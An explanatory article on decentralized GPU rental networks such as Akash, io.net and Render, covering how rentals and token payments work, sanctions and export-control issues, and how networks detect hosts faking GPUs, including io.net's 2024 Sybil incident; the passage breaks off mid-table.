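# Decentralized GPU marketplaces and token networks for AI compute

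## What is a decentralized GPU marketplace?

A decentralized GPU marketplace is a service for renting graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, from many independent owners. Shared software, often a blockchain, matches owners with customers and handles payment. Akash, io.net, Render and Aethir are well-known examples, and each has its own crypto token. The owner who offers a GPU is the host, and the person or company that rents it is the customer. (Akash calls them "provider" and "tenant", and Render calls its hosts "node operators".) The marketplaces compete mainly on price with large cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). Some also let customers rent without giving a name, which is why people concerned with sanctions and US limits on AI chips take an interest in them.

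### Why AI work runs on GPUs

A neural network's computation is mostly multiplication of large tables of numbers, which a computer can split into thousands of small, independent calculations. An ordinary processor handles a few of these at a time, while a GPU, originally designed to draw video-game graphics, handles thousands at once. Nvidia makes most of the GPUs used for AI. Its data-center models, such as the A100 and H100, have a lot of memory and fast links to neighboring chips. Its consumer cards for gaming PCs cost far less but have less memory, which limits the size of the model they can hold.

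AI jobs differ in how much hardware they need. The heaviest is pretraining, or training from scratch, in which a developer starts with random values for a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that make it up) and adjusts them over an enormous dataset until the model works. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, such as a company's own documents. Inference means running a finished model to produce output, such as an answer in a chat. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of the field by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), reports that training a large model can take tens of thousands of GPUs in parallel. By contrast, 16 H100 GPUs are enough to serve DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters.

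The difference matters because in the usual training methods every GPU must exchange results with the others after each step, so one slow or broken machine can hold up the rest. Neighboring GPUs in a data center exchange data at several terabits per second, thousands of times faster than a good home connection of one gigabit per second. Distance also adds delay. Allen and colleagues cite about 73 milliseconds between AWS data centers on the US east and west coasts in November 2025. Scattered GPUs are therefore poorly suited to training a large model from scratch, but much better suited to inference that can wait a little, such as summarizing a meeting. Even when a marketplace's GPUs have many owners, a customer who rents eight H100s in one machine from one host still gets the fast links.

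### Renting from an ordinary cloud

Most people who need a GPU for a few hours rent one. Renting computing capacity over the internet is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The customer opens an account with a company such as AWS or Google Cloud, enters contact details and a payment card, and picks a machine. The company starts the machine in one of its data centers, and the customer logs in remotely and pays for the time until shutting it down. The same company owns the chips, keeps the logs, sends the bill and can close the account.

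That arrangement works less well when chips are short. *The Supercloud for AI Is Live*, Horn's post announcing Akash's GPU market, describes how large clouds tend to hold back their fastest GPUs for "reserved instances", which big customers book in advance for a fixed period. Someone who wants a single GPU at short notice may find none. Horn was selling an alternative, but GPUs were in fact scarce in 2023.

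A "know your customer" (KYC) check establishes who a customer is, and who owns or controls it, before or while a business serves it. Banks have to do this, but opening a cloud account is not the same as passing a KYC check. A payment card is weaker evidence of identity because it shows only that a bank issued a card to somebody, not who owns or controls the company using the account. Akash Network's documentation blurs this distinction by listing a credit card as "KYC for verification".

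### When the GPUs belong to many owners

A decentralized GPU marketplace replaces a single cloud company with many hosts. The argument for this is that it puts idle hardware to use. In *What Is Decentralized GPU Computing*, io.net says a data center takes 18 to 24 months to build, while millions of GPUs sit unused in gaming PCs, crypto-mining farms, university labs and mid-size data centers. The argument has some merit, but those millions include very different hardware. A gaming card that is free overnight can serve a small model but doesn't relieve a shortage of H100s.

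For the customer, using a decentralized GPU marketplace can be much like using an ordinary cloud. On Akash, the customer describes the machine in a short text file, hosts bid for the job, and the customer picks one. But the machine belongs to a stranger, who has physical control of it and may have overstated its capabilities. Information about the customer is also split between the payment website and the host. The website may have a card number without knowing what the job is, while the host sees a program running on its machine and may never learn the customer's name.

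Decentralized GPU marketplaces use crypto to handle payment between strangers in many countries. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and a token is a unit recorded on it. To hold or spend tokens, a person uses a wallet, a program or device that stores a secret key. Anyone can create a wallet in minutes, and the owner appears on the ledger only as a string of characters. Token prices swing, which is awkward for a lease that runs for months, so Akash introduced payment in USDC alongside its first GPUs. USDC is a stablecoin, a token whose issuer aims to keep it worth one US dollar. Akash's current documentation describes its own dollar-pegged credit, ACT, which customers get by paying with a card or by destroying AKT, the network's main token.

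These networks are a type of decentralized physical infrastructure network (DePIN), which pays independent owners in tokens to supply physical equipment. Volunteers have long lent their computers to Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins. Allen and colleagues distinguish DePIN from such efforts by its use of blockchain systems for payment. *Decentralized Physical Infrastructure Network (DePIN)* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to a Twitter poll that the crypto research firm Messari ran in November 2022, where "DePIN" won with 31.6% of the votes. Earlier candidates included "MachineFi" and "TIPIN".

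GPU networks are somewhat unusual among decentralized physical infrastructure networks (DePINs). *A Survey of Decentralized Physical Infrastructure Network, Research Directions, and Open Challenges* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes four roles in a typical DePIN: device manufacturers, developers, "miners" who install the devices, and users. The wireless network Helium fits this description well, since its participants install hotspots that manufacturers build for the network. GPU networks fit less well, because Nvidia builds GPUs for other buyers, and hosts can move them in and out of a network as prices change. GPU networks also depend less on location. Lin and colleagues separate networks that depend on place, such as Wi-Fi coverage, from those that share digital resources, such as storage and computing power. A hotspot in Lisbon is useful only there, while a GPU in Lisbon can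 serve customers in almost any country, which makes borders harder to enforce.

### The networks

**Akash** began as a market for general cloud computing. Its co-founder Adam Bozanich told Equinix, a data-center company, that the founders lacked the capital to build data centers and noticed how much existing capacity went unused. Equinix's article puts the unused share at about 85% but doesn't define the figure. Greg Osuri is chief executive of Overclock Labs, the company that created the network, according to Software Engineering Daily's *A Decentralized Compute Marketplace with Greg Osuri* (2024). Nvidia GPUs became available on Akash in 2023, The Block reported. AkashML, a managed inference service, had launched by late November 2025, according to Akash Network's *Q4 2025 Report*.

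Akash is moving from its own blockchain, which its developers built with software from the Cosmos project, to Solana, a large public blockchain. Akash (2026) confirmed the move on November 2, 2026, just after token holders voted to move the token. *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain* (Daodu, 2026) reports that 97.3% voted in favor, on a turnout of 69.4%. Moving the marketplace itself needs a second vote, for which Akash has set no date, and the plan calls for a trial of at least six weeks with 25 or more hosts.

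**io.net** is an aggregator that pools GPUs from independent data centers, crypto miners and other networks, including Render. It can group machines from different hosts into one cluster. Ahmad Shadid founded it and Tory Green took over in 2024, according to OurWorld's *io.net*, a third-party profile. Its token, IO, runs on Solana. Because io.net draws on other networks, the same GPU can be counted in two networks' totals.

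**Render** comes from film and animation. Jules Urbach's graphics company OTOY founded it to let 3D artists borrow idle consumer GPUs for rendering, the slow process of turning a 3D scene into finished images. According to the Render Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the token dates from 2017 and the network launched publicly in 2020. In 2023 OTOY handed stewardship to a foundation and the network moved to Solana. A newer branch, the Render Compute Network, offers similar consumer hardware for inference, fine-tuning and other AI work.

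**Aethir** gets most of its GPUs from data-center operators and rents them largely to businesses for AI and cloud gaming. Its token, ATH, began trading in 2024.

**Salad** works at the other end of the hardware range. The Utah company runs customers' jobs on gaming PCs while their owners are away. It started by mining cryptocurrency on those PCs and later turned to cloud work. It built this business on ordinary company accounts, and PC owners collect a balance they can exchange for rewards such as gift cards.

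**Vast.ai** and **RunPod** also let customers rent other people's GPUs but don't depend on a token, which shows that a token isn't essential. Vast.ai is a company-run marketplace where hosts list machines at prices they set themselves. RunPod, also a company, has rented out both GPUs in partner data centers and GPUs that belong to smaller independent hosts. A token adds a way to attract hosts before there are enough customers to pay them, and a way to pay without a bank.

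### From open protocol to company-run platform

All seven services connect many hosts with many customers, but they differ in how much one organization controls. One way to compare them is to ask what would still work if the company behind the service closed. One extreme is an open protocol, a set of public rules that any host or customer can follow with their own software. The other is a platform whose accounts, matching and payments all run on one company's servers. Allen and colleagues note that many crypto projects are "decentralized in name only", so the label alone is weak evidence that control is shared.

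Akash is nearest the open end of the scale. Its documentation describes how a customer with a wallet can use a command-line program to lease from a host with "No KYC". Most newcomers will probably want a front end, meaning a website or app through which customers reach a network. Akash's front end, Console, takes cards, manages the customer's wallet and offers a 30-day trial. This part of Akash looks much like a company. Overclock Labs asked token holders to pay for running Console, customer support and the trial program in late 2025 and early 2026, and its *Core Engineering* proposal sought money for protocol work in spring 2026. Token holders can refuse, but votes are weighted by tokens held, so large holders have more say. A rental's place on the scale thus depends on the customer's route as well as the network, because customers can rent the same Akash host either through a company that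 holds their card details or without going through a company.

Render is only partly decentralized. Its foundation brings in new hosts as demand requires and still holds a "freeze authority" over the Solana token, which lets it lock token accounts. The foundation describes this power as a safeguard against software risk. OTOY runs the largest service on the network.

| Service | Own token | What depends on a company or foundation |
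|---|---|---|
| Akash | AKT | Console and card payments, which a wallet user can avoid; much of the core engineering |
| Render | RENDER | Admission of hosts; the largest front end |
| io.net | IO | Customer accounts; grouping GPUs into clusters |
| Aethir | ATH | Admission of large hosts; contracts with business customers |
| Salad, Vast.ai, RunPod | None in their core business | Accounts, matching and payment |

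io.net and Aethir could reasonably be swapped in this order, but the two ends are clearer. A regulator who wants Salad or RunPod to check a customer can write to the company. On Akash's wallet route, the regulator could try the host, the programmers or the token holders, but none of them has the customer's name.

### Sanctions and export controls

US law restricts dealings with foreign parties through sanctions and export controls, which are easy to confuse. Sanctions, administered by the Treasury Department, depend mainly on who the other party is. If a person or company is on the Treasury's blocking list, Americans generally may not do business with them, whether that means renting them an old gaming card or an H100. The same applies to companies at least half owned by listed parties. Export controls, administered by the Commerce Department, depend on the item, its destination, its user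 and its intended use. A Chinese software firm that is on no list can buy American office software and rent an ordinary web server, but a supplier needs a license to ship it the most advanced AI chips. Such a firm is export-restricted but not sanctioned. Some parties are both, and for Iran and North Korea the two systems together rule out nearly all dealings. Export controls fit rented computing awkwardly because the chip stays where it is and only its use crosses a border. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 addresses this situation.

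## How does a rental work, from request to payment?

Every marketplace has to match a customer with a host, start the customer's program on the host's machine and move money between them. Akash does the matching and payment on a public blockchain, so outsiders can follow most of a rental. io.net and Render leave more of the work to a company or foundation.

### Renting a GPU on Akash

Suppose a customer wants one H100 to run a language model for a day or two. The customer starts by writing a deployment file, which names the software, lists the hardware it needs and sets the highest price the customer will pay. The software has to be packaged as a container, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run the same way on any host's machine.

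The customer submits the hardware list and price ceiling to the Akash blockchain, along with a deposit. Akash's *Deployment Lifecycle* puts the minimum deposit at $5 for customers who rent through Console's programming interface. The request opens an order, and hosts have about five minutes to bid on it, according to Akash's *Deployments & Lifecycle*. The bidding is a reverse auction, in which sellers compete for a buyer by offering lower prices, and no bid can be above the ceiling. Hosts also have to put down a deposit with each bid, which they get back when the bid closes. Akash's *How does the Marketplace work?* gives performance and security as reasons for this deposit. Without it, anyone could flood the market with bids at almost no cost.

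The customer chooses among the bids and may pay a little more for a host that is closer or has a better record. The auction lowers prices more when more hosts have the right GPU free. The price ceiling is public, so a host that expects no competing bids has little reason to bid far below it.

Accepting a bid creates a lease, which fixes the price and reserves the hardware. The customer's software then sends the host a manifest, the instructions for running the container. The host's machine downloads the container and runs it outside the blockchain, and the customer connects to it over the internet.

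The customer's deposit sits in an escrow account until the host earns it. Akash sets prices per block, a batch of transactions that the network adds to its ledger. Akash's *BME Testnet Overview* equates ten blocks with about a minute, or roughly 600 an hour. Akash's *GPU Rental Pricing* listed an average of $2.73 an hour for an H100 in late 2026, slightly less than half a cent per block. Transferring such small sums every six seconds would clog the ledger, so the software calculates how much the host has earned so far and transfers it when the host withdraws money or the lease ends.

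An Akash lease has no end date and runs until the customer closes it, the host pulls out or the escrow account is empty. If the customer closes it, the unspent deposit is returned. A host can end the lease at any time by closing its bid, which shuts down the customer's program and stops the charges, so anyone running a long job needs to save its progress regularly. Even after the host pulls out, only the customer can close the deployment and recover what is left in escrow, according to Akash's guide for hosts. An upgrade in October 2025 let hosts record why a lease ended, which Akash says helps developers whose programs stop unexpectedly.

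### What the blockchain records

Akash records customers' requests, hosts' bids, leases and settlement payments on its blockchain (von der Assen, Killer and colleagues, 2024, *Performance Analysis of Decentralized Physical Infrastructure Networks and Centralized Clouds*). Anyone can look up which wallet rented what hardware, from which host, at what price and for how long.

The ledger doesn't contain the customer's data or the program's output. Akash's *Architectural Overview* calls the manifest a public, signed document on the blockchain, but *Deployments & Lifecycle* says the customer uploads it to the host once there is a lease. The second description fits the software better. The hardware requirements and price ceiling go on the blockchain, but the full manifest goes to the host, and the ledger holds only a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the manifest.

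An investigator could therefore find out that a certain wallet leased eight H100s for a week, but not whether the customer fine-tuned a model on them or rendered a film. If the customer rented through Console, any link between the wallet and a person is in the company's records.

### How io.net and Render assign jobs

On io.net, the customer asks for a number of GPUs of a certain type, and io.net picks suitable machines instead of having the customer choose among bids. It joins the machines into a cluster, a group of computers that work on one job, using Ray, open-source software that began at the University of California, Berkeley. Ray's scheduler splits a program into tasks, sends each task to a free machine and can rerun it elsewhere if a machine drops out. This works well for a job that divides into independent pieces, such as writing captions for a million images. However, Ray doesn't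 fix slow connections between hosts.

io.net also pays hosts for being available. When it launched its token in 2024, it set aside new IO for hosts whose machines were online and passed its checks, including for hours when nobody rented them. An Akash lease pays a host only while it has a customer. Availability pay helps a young network attract hosts before it has much business, but it also rewards people who register GPUs they don't have, so io.net relies heavily on its hardware checks.

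Render decides in advance which hosts may take jobs. Render Network Foundation's *RNP-021* (2025), a draft proposal from November, describes its plans for AI work on data-center GPUs. The first places in the program would be limited to verified operators, and Render's team would test their hardware's speed. Customers would choose a type of GPU, and Render would give the job to an approved host that has one online. The draft also proposes an auction in which hosts set their own asking prices, which would make Render work more like Akash.

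Until that auction exists, hosts would earn a set number of tokens. A host gets 2 RENDER a week for staying online throughout, and a job reward on top:

job reward = 25 RENDER × hardware multiplier × (hours worked ÷ 168)

The multiplier is 1 for an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, and 5 for an H200, a data-center chip with more memory than the H100. A host that works 100 of the 168 hours in a week would earn about 15 RENDER in job rewards with the RTX 4090 and about 74 with the H200.

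For large orders, Render would instead act much like an ordinary reseller. If a customer wanted 200 H100s for a week, the foundation would rent them from a supplier, probably with ordinary money, and give the customer access. Approved hosts could compete for the order if they had enough machines.

Salad is joining Render as a subnet, a part of the network with its own operator. Bob Miles, Salad's founder and chief executive, announced in *RNP-023 Approved* that Render's community had voted for the plan. It has three stages:

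1. Owners of gaming PCs can take their rewards in RENDER.
2. Customers can pay into their Salad accounts with RENDER.
3. All of Salad's payments run through RENDER and Render's burn-and-mint system.

Salad's customer products won't change, and Salad will still run the accounts and send containers to the PCs, so the plan mainly changes how money moves. Miles says Salad designed the integration so that its business would destroy more RENDER than it creates.

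### Following a $100 payment

Burn and mint is a token design in which customers' payments destroy tokens and hosts receive newly created ones. Akash's version went live on March 23, 2026 (Javed, 2026, *Q1 2026 Report*). Before that, customers who paid in USDC had little reason to buy AKT, and AKT holders wanted network growth to create demand for the token. Under the new system, every payment passes through AKT, while customers and hosts still deal in dollars.

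The dollar credit, ACT, makes this possible. One ACT pays for $1 of computing, and customers can't trade it or send it to one another. Suppose a customer pays $100 by card at a time when AKT costs $0.50, a round figure near the $0.61 that Daodu reported on November 3, 2026. The money then moves as follows:

1. Console uses the $100 to buy 200 AKT on a crypto exchange.
2. Console burns the 200 AKT, and the system creates 100 ACT for the customer.
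3. The customer rents a GPU, and the ACT passes to the host as the lease runs. At $2.73 an hour, 100 ACT lasts about 37 hours on an H100.
4. The host burns the 100 ACT and receives $100 worth of AKT at the current price.

A customer with a wallet skips the first step and burns AKT directly. The initial rules also set a 0.25% spread on these conversions (25 cents on $100), which the rest of this example excludes.

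Akash's documents differ on the last step. In the design that Akash completed in March 2026, the system automatically pays hosts in AKT. In Akash's *Provider Settlement*, written for testers before the launch, hosts receive ACT and decide when to convert it. Javed also describes hosts receiving ACT in the live system, so they probably control when to convert. A host that expects AKT to fall loses nothing by waiting, because its ACT keeps its dollar value.

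"Burn" is also a loose term for the second step, because the AKT goes into a vault, where nobody can trade it. When a host converts its ACT, it receives AKT from the vault first, and the system creates new AKT only if the vault doesn't have enough.

### What happens if AKT halves in price

The host receives $100 worth of AKT whatever the price, so the number of tokens depends on the price on the day of conversion. For a payment of D dollars, the change in the number of AKT in circulation is

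change in supply = D ÷ (price at payout) − D ÷ (price at burn)

The table applies this to the $100 rental, as if it were the only one on the network.

| AKT price when the host converts | AKT owed to the host | Paid from the vault | Newly created | Change in circulating supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 (doubled) | 100 | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| $0.50 (unchanged) | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| $0.25 (halved) | 400 | 200 | 200 | +200 |

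If the price halves, the customer has received $100 of computing and the host has $100 of AKT, but there are 200 more AKT in circulation than before the rental. Everyone who holds AKT bears the cost, because each token is now a smaller share of the total. The host may also lose a little, because the system uses a 30-minute average price that lags behind the market in a fast fall, so the tokens may be worth slightly less than $100 when they arrive.

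This is less favorable than Akash's publicity suggests. A workload shrinks the supply of AKT only if the token's price rises between the burn and the payout, but Javed (2026), in *What Burn-Mint Equilibrium Means for Akash*, writes that the system turns every workload into "a deflationary event". Javed also describes the tokens left over after a price rise as permanently removed from supply. Under the published design, they stay in the vault, where they can cover later payouts.

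These amounts are tiny for a single rental, but they grow with the amount of ACT that customers and hosts hold when AKT's price moves. Say they hold 1 million ACT, all created when AKT was at $0.50, and AKT's price halves before anyone converts it. The system would have to add 2 million AKT to the supply. That is about 0.7% of the 279 million in circulation in September 2025, a figure Akash takes from the price-tracking site CoinMarketCap. Credits worth $1 million would be a lot for this network, since total spending on Akash since its launch had only just passed $5 million when Javed reported on the first quarter of 2026.

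Akash tries to limit the damage with a measure called the collateral ratio:

collateral ratio = value of the AKT in the vault ÷ value of outstanding ACT

At a ratio of 1, the vault holds exactly enough to pay everyone. The system issues a warning below 0.95 and stops creating ACT below 0.90. Hosts can still convert the ACT they have. Until the ratio recovers, customers can pay in AKT directly, which exposes them to changes in its price. In the example, halving the price of AKT lowers the ratio from 1 to 0.5, well below the 0.90 threshold.

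A much smaller drop could be enough. AKT fell 12.1% in the week before Daodu's report, which would lower the ratio from 1 to about 0.88 in a vault with no reserve and no new deposits. Akash's design includes a starting reserve of AKT for this reason, and new deposits at the lower price also help while the system still accepts them. But once the ratio is below 1, payouts lower it further, because each ACT converted takes a dollar's worth of AKT out of a vault that holds less than a dollar per ACT. If the host in the example converts 50 of its 100 ACT after the price halves, the vault is empty, and only new AKT can cover the other 50.

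Javed argues that arbitrage, in which traders profit from price differences and so remove them, will restore the balance. With an ordinary stablecoin, traders can buy coins for less than a dollar and redeem them for a full one, but nobody can buy ACT from its owner, so it's hard to see how the usual arbitrage would work. A recovery in the AKT price or a payment into the vault seems more likely to restore the balance.

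Akash tested the system for two weeks before launch, using 52 scenarios. Testers found one bug, in which the system stopped creating ACT when it should only have issued a warning. Akash fixed it and found no further failures. The tests are good evidence that the software follows its rules, but weaker evidence of what would happen in a real crash, when many hosts might convert and sell at once.

Render's burn-and-mint system links payment and reward more loosely. In *RNP-021*'s example, a customer pays $2.00 an hour for an H200, of which $1.90 goes to burning RENDER and $0.10 to the network operator. But under the interim formula, the host's reward is a fixed number of tokens. An H200 that works a full week would bring in $319 for burning and earn its host 127 RENDER, including the 2 for availability. These amounts are equal in value only if RENDER costs about $2.51. Above that price, the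 network creates more tokens for the host than the customer's payment destroys, and below it, the host earns less than the customer paid. Akash hosts avoid this problem because their pay is fixed in dollars.

### Which steps need a company?

On Akash, the rental process depends on whether the customer uses Console or their own wallet. Akash's *Deploy with akt* describes a command-line program that lets the customer either sign each step with a key on their own computer or send it through Console.

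| Step | Through Console | With the customer's own wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the request and the lease | Console, with a wallet it manages | The customer's own software |
| Getting ACT | Console takes the card payment and buys AKT | The customer buys AKT and burns it |
| Auction, lease record and escrow | Akash blockchain | Akash blockchain |
| Running the container | The host | The host |

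Wallet users can avoid the command line by running Console Air, a visual interface from Akash Network, themselves. The wallet route avoids an identity check, but it still depends on someone selling the customer AKT and on outside price feeds, which burn and mint uses to value AKT. If those feeds fail or disagree too much, the system stops converting tokens.

Overclock Labs asked the network's community fund for $620,342 to pay for software support and maintenance in the second quarter of 2026, including about 3,900 hours of support work. If the company closed, existing leases could continue and wallet users could probably open new ones, but fixing a serious bug would be much harder.

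io.net and Render would have more trouble. io.net's own systems choose the machines and build the cluster, so new rentals would stop if the company did. Without OTOY and the foundation, RENDER tokens would still move from wallet to wallet, but nobody would be assigning jobs.

### Akash's move to Solana

Akash plans to move from its current blockchain to Solana. In October 2025, before Akash chose Solana, The Block reported that Greg Osuri was looking for a new chain with security, liquidity and a strong community. Liquidity, the ease of buying and selling without moving the price, has mattered more since burn and mint was introduced, because every card payment now involves buying AKT.

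The November 2026 vote covers only the token. Daodu reports that holders can exchange AKT one-for-one for the new token on Solana through a one-way portal that stays open for two years. The new token was due two to three weeks after the vote if it passed two independent audits. The marketplace still needs its own vote, and the plan adds a 14-day rehearsal for it after the trial with hosts.

In the meantime, auctions, leases and escrow work as before. The portal to Solana is one-way and the marketplace still burns AKT on the old chain, so wallet customers may need to keep some tokens there. As other holders move their AKT to Solana, less will be left to trade on the exchange where Console buys it, which could make Console's purchases more expensive.

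Once the marketplace moves, Solana's validators, the computers that maintain its ledger, will record the leases. Akash will no longer have to pay for about 100 validators of its own. Akash expects the whole marketplace to cost 0.075 SOL a day in Solana fees, or about $7 at the price Daodu gives. The customer would still write a deployment file and choose a host, and the container would still run on the host's machine.

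Cheaper record-keeping doesn't protect the token's price. Daodu points out that Helium's and Render's tokens lost 81% and 89% of their value after moving to Solana, while Solana's own token gained 120%. Two cases aren't enough to show that the moves caused the losses. A slow decline like these would also harm Akash's burn and mint system less than a sudden crash, because the supply of AKT depends only on how much the price changes between each burn and its payout. Akash's design assumes that an average customer holds about a week's worth of credit.

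### Forward contracts for GPU time

An Akash lease starts immediately and has no end date, so a company can't use one to reserve GPUs it will need in three months. Akash's earlier *Reserved Instances* proposed that hosts offer lower prices for commitments of three to twelve months, with the customer's money for the whole period held in escrow from the start. At the time, customers who wanted to reserve capacity had to arrange it manually with the host.

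Overclock Labs announced a more ambitious version on November 17, 2026, in *Akash Unveils Akash Forwards, Bringing Commodity-Style Forward Trading to AI Compute* (2026). A forward contract is an agreement to buy something on a future date at a price set today. For example, a customer who needs eight H100s for a week in March, or 1,344 GPU-hours, could use a forward at $2.73 an hour to fix the cost at about $3,670. If the market price rose to $4 by then, the same week would cost $5,376 without the contract. If the price fell, the customer would overpay, but the host could still count on the agreed income.

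Overclock Labs designed its forwards for physical delivery, so the customer receives GPU time. *The Basis of Intelligence*, an analysis by the US law firm Cahill, discusses computing futures from the exchange operators CME Group and ICE that pay out in cash instead. These let a company protect itself against rising prices but don't supply it with a GPU. Cahill also argues that an hour of GPU time fits the definition of a "commodity" in US law, which would bring these contracts under commodities regulation.

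Delivery is the harder promise to keep. If prices rise before the agreed date, a host can make more money by breaking the contract and renting to someone else. Under an ordinary Akash lease, a host can leave at any time and still recover its bid deposit. A forward needs a stronger commitment, such as a large deposit that the host loses if it doesn't deliver. In late 2026, Akash's website still listed the contracts as "coming soon".

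## How does a network know that the GPU is real and does the work?

A decentralized GPU marketplace can't inspect every machine in person, so it gets most of its information about a GPU from software on the host's computer, and the host can tamper with that software. A dishonest host might register a GPU that doesn't exist, present a gaming card as an H100, rent one card to two customers at once, or return made-up results without running the job.

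### When does a fake GPU pay?

io.net pays hosts for being online, so a convincing fake GPU can earn money there even if nobody rents it. Faking is less tempting on Akash, where a customer who finds no H100 in the machine will close the lease.

Suppose a network pays $10 a day in tokens for an available GPU, and faking one costs $1 a day. The host has also put down a stake, a deposit that the network can take if it catches the host cheating. These figures are invented. If r is the daily reward, c the daily cost of faking, S the stake and q the chance that the network catches the fake on a given day (which also costs the host that day's reward), then

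expected daily profit = (1 − q) × r − q × S − c

Cheating pays when this is above zero, which means when

q < (r − c) ÷ (r + S)

With no stake, the right-hand side is 0.9, so faking is profitable unless the network catches at least 90% of fakes every day. With a $500 stake, it falls to about 0.018, so catching 2% a day is enough.

| Chance of catching a fake each day | Stake that removes the profit |
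|---|---|
| 50% | $8 |
| 10% | $80 |
| 1% | $890 |
| 0.1% | $8,990 |

The formula also covers hosts that exaggerate their hardware. If a host passes off a gaming card as an H100, r is the difference between the rewards for the two cards. Once a trick works for one fake GPU, the host can repeat it thousands of times. Security researchers call posing as many participants a Sybil attack.

### The fake GPUs on io.net in April 2024

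In March 2024, io.net raised $30 million at a valuation of $1 billion and began a rewards program for hosts. Hosts expected an airdrop, a free distribution of the IO token. The token didn't exist yet, so hosts had no IO stake to lose.

The number of connected GPUs then grew very quickly. Ahmad Shadid, io.net's chief executive at the time, later said that the new devices had looked normal at first and sent valid "heartbeats", the regular signals that show a device is online (reprinted in CryptoRank's *io.net CEO details recent Sybil attack and new security measures*, 2024). There had been an earlier warning in the form of a "fake worker" incident in early April, for which the team thought it had found a workaround, according to IO Content Hub's *Token and Reward Related News*.

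Around April 18, about 1.8 million fake GPUs tried to connect to io.net, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. The attackers imitated the signals of real GPUs. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* adds that people were selling virtualized GPUs, and that someone used leaked user IDs to make fake machines appear on io.net's public network page.

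Martin Shkreli, a former drug-company executive, pointed to four different GPU counts for io.net: 7,648, 11,107, 69,415 and 564,306 (quoted in Chainspot, 2024). The highest is about 74 times the lowest. In reply to a post about a possible competing product, an io.net executive hinted that Shkreli had an ulterior motive, but such a motive wouldn't explain why the counts differed.

Shadid published a post-mortem on April 28. The counts had shrunk as follows:

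| What io.net counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Machines on the network, as recently reported | Over 500,000 |
| Machines "verified" after a first round of tests | 120,000 |
| GPUs that were real, active and able to join a cluster | About 12,000 |

The first round of tests was too easy, since the final count was only a tenth of the "verified" figure. But the other 490,000 or so machines may not all have been fake. ABMedia, a Chinese-language crypto news site, reports that io.net's security update came at the same time as the snapshot for the first round of rewards. Honest hosts who hadn't restarted and updated their software lost their connection to the system that recorded uptime, and the number of active GPUs fell from 600,000 to 10,000. All of these counts come from io.net, and Protos noted that outsiders had trouble checking them.

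io.net patched its software, added a firewall and changed its dashboard to show connected and verified devices separately. Shadid apologized, promised a public list of known bugs and went ahead with a second rewards round from May 1 to May 30. io.net has since added stakes and announced another check, "Proof of AI", with the AI company FLock. InvestingCube's *FLock and Io.net Partner on “Proof of AI” for Decentralized Compute Verification* describes exaggerated hardware claims as a common way to cheat such networks.

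### Puzzles and benchmarks

io.net now sends every device a puzzle each hour, as its *Proof of Work* page explains. The device has to find a number that produces a certain pattern, such as a row of zeros, which takes a great many guesses but is quick to check. A weak processor posing as a powerful GPU is too slow. The software also measures the device's memory, because two cards can guess at similar speeds and have very different amounts of it. A device that fails may lose its verified status and its rewards.

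Passing shows that a processor of about the right speed and memory was available at that time, but not what it did for the rest of the hour or how fast the connections between GPUs are. io.net's *Business technical* describes a separate method, "Proof of Time-Lock", which is meant to show that a GPU's full power goes to the customer throughout a rental.

Puzzles can also inconvenience honest hosts. io.net's puzzles can keep a device partly busy for up to 15 minutes an hour. A correctly configured device occasionally runs out of time, and Windows machines with more than three GPUs often fail. These errors are more serious if a host can lose its stake for failing a check.

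*AEP-86*, Akash Network's proposal for grading hosts, deals with machines that misreport their hardware. Even unaltered reporting software can get false answers, because the host controls everything beneath it. The host could replace the system files that list the hardware, or run the software in a virtual machine that presents made-up components. Akash's proposed software would therefore check each property in several ways and flag disagreements. For a GPU, it would compare the answer from Nvidia's software with the identification code on the card itself.

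As a final safeguard, AEP-86 would require a machine that claims eight A100s to work as fast as eight A100s. That is hard to fake, although a host could borrow the GPUs for a test it knew was coming. An earlier Akash governance proposal listed by Polkachu suggested running benchmarks at unpredictable times. For its higher grades, AEP-86 would also test machines while customers are using them, to catch hosts who have rented out more than they own.

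### How large are the stakes?

io.net asks for at least 200 IO per GPU, and more for GPUs that earn more. In the examples in io.net's *IO Staking*, four RTX 4070 gaming cards need 800 IO and eight H100s need 16,000. Tying the stake to the reward makes sense, because the reward is what tempts the host. A host who wants the stake back has to wait 14 days, which makes it harder to cheat and leave before anyone notices. If io.net takes part of a stake, the host has a month to appeal before io.net burns the tokens. According to io.net's *Proposed Device Block Reward Multiplier*, a new calculation from July 2025 could raise the stake for some devices.

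Aethir is stricter. If a GPU performs below its declared specification, the host loses the entire stake and has three days to appeal, according to Aethir's *Slashing Mechanism*. The forfeited stake goes into a pool that compensates customers, who would get nothing if it were burned.

Under AEP-86, Akash hosts in the top three grades would deposit 50 to 200 AKT per GPU, plus smaller amounts for processors, memory and storage. At the AKT price of $0.61 that Daodu reported in November 2026, that is about $31 to $122 per GPU. An H100 rented at $2.73 an hour earns that much in 11 to 45 hours. Confiscating a deposit would require a vote by token holders. A host with steady business would probably worry more about losing its grade than its deposit. If a token's price falls, any stake held in it is worth fewer dollars, but a host paid in dollars can still gain just as much from cheating.

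### Measuring what a GPU can deliver

A GPU can be genuine and still do less than its data sheet suggests, because it overheats, has slow connections or is partly in use. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a unit of measurement that allows for this. The researchers, who work at KunlunMeta Research in Shanghai, designed the unit for their own distributed computing network, D-PIN, so they have an interest in showing that D-PIN works.

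Their unit combines a chip's computing speed, memory size, memory speed, connection speed and energy efficiency into one score, with the H100 set at 1. They then adjust the total for the machine:

deliverable compute = nominal compute × connection factor × heat factor × fault factor × (1 − share in use)

A machine with eight fully connected H100s has a nominal score of 8 and a connection factor of 0.95, so it can deliver 7.6 when it is idle and in good condition. If heat slows the chips by 10% and another customer is using a quarter of the machine, that drops to about 5.1.

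D-PIN checks hosts' claims with a schedule of small tests:

| What D-PIN tests | How often |
|---|---|
| A large matrix multiplication | Every 5 minutes |
| Location, to within 50 km | Every 15 minutes |
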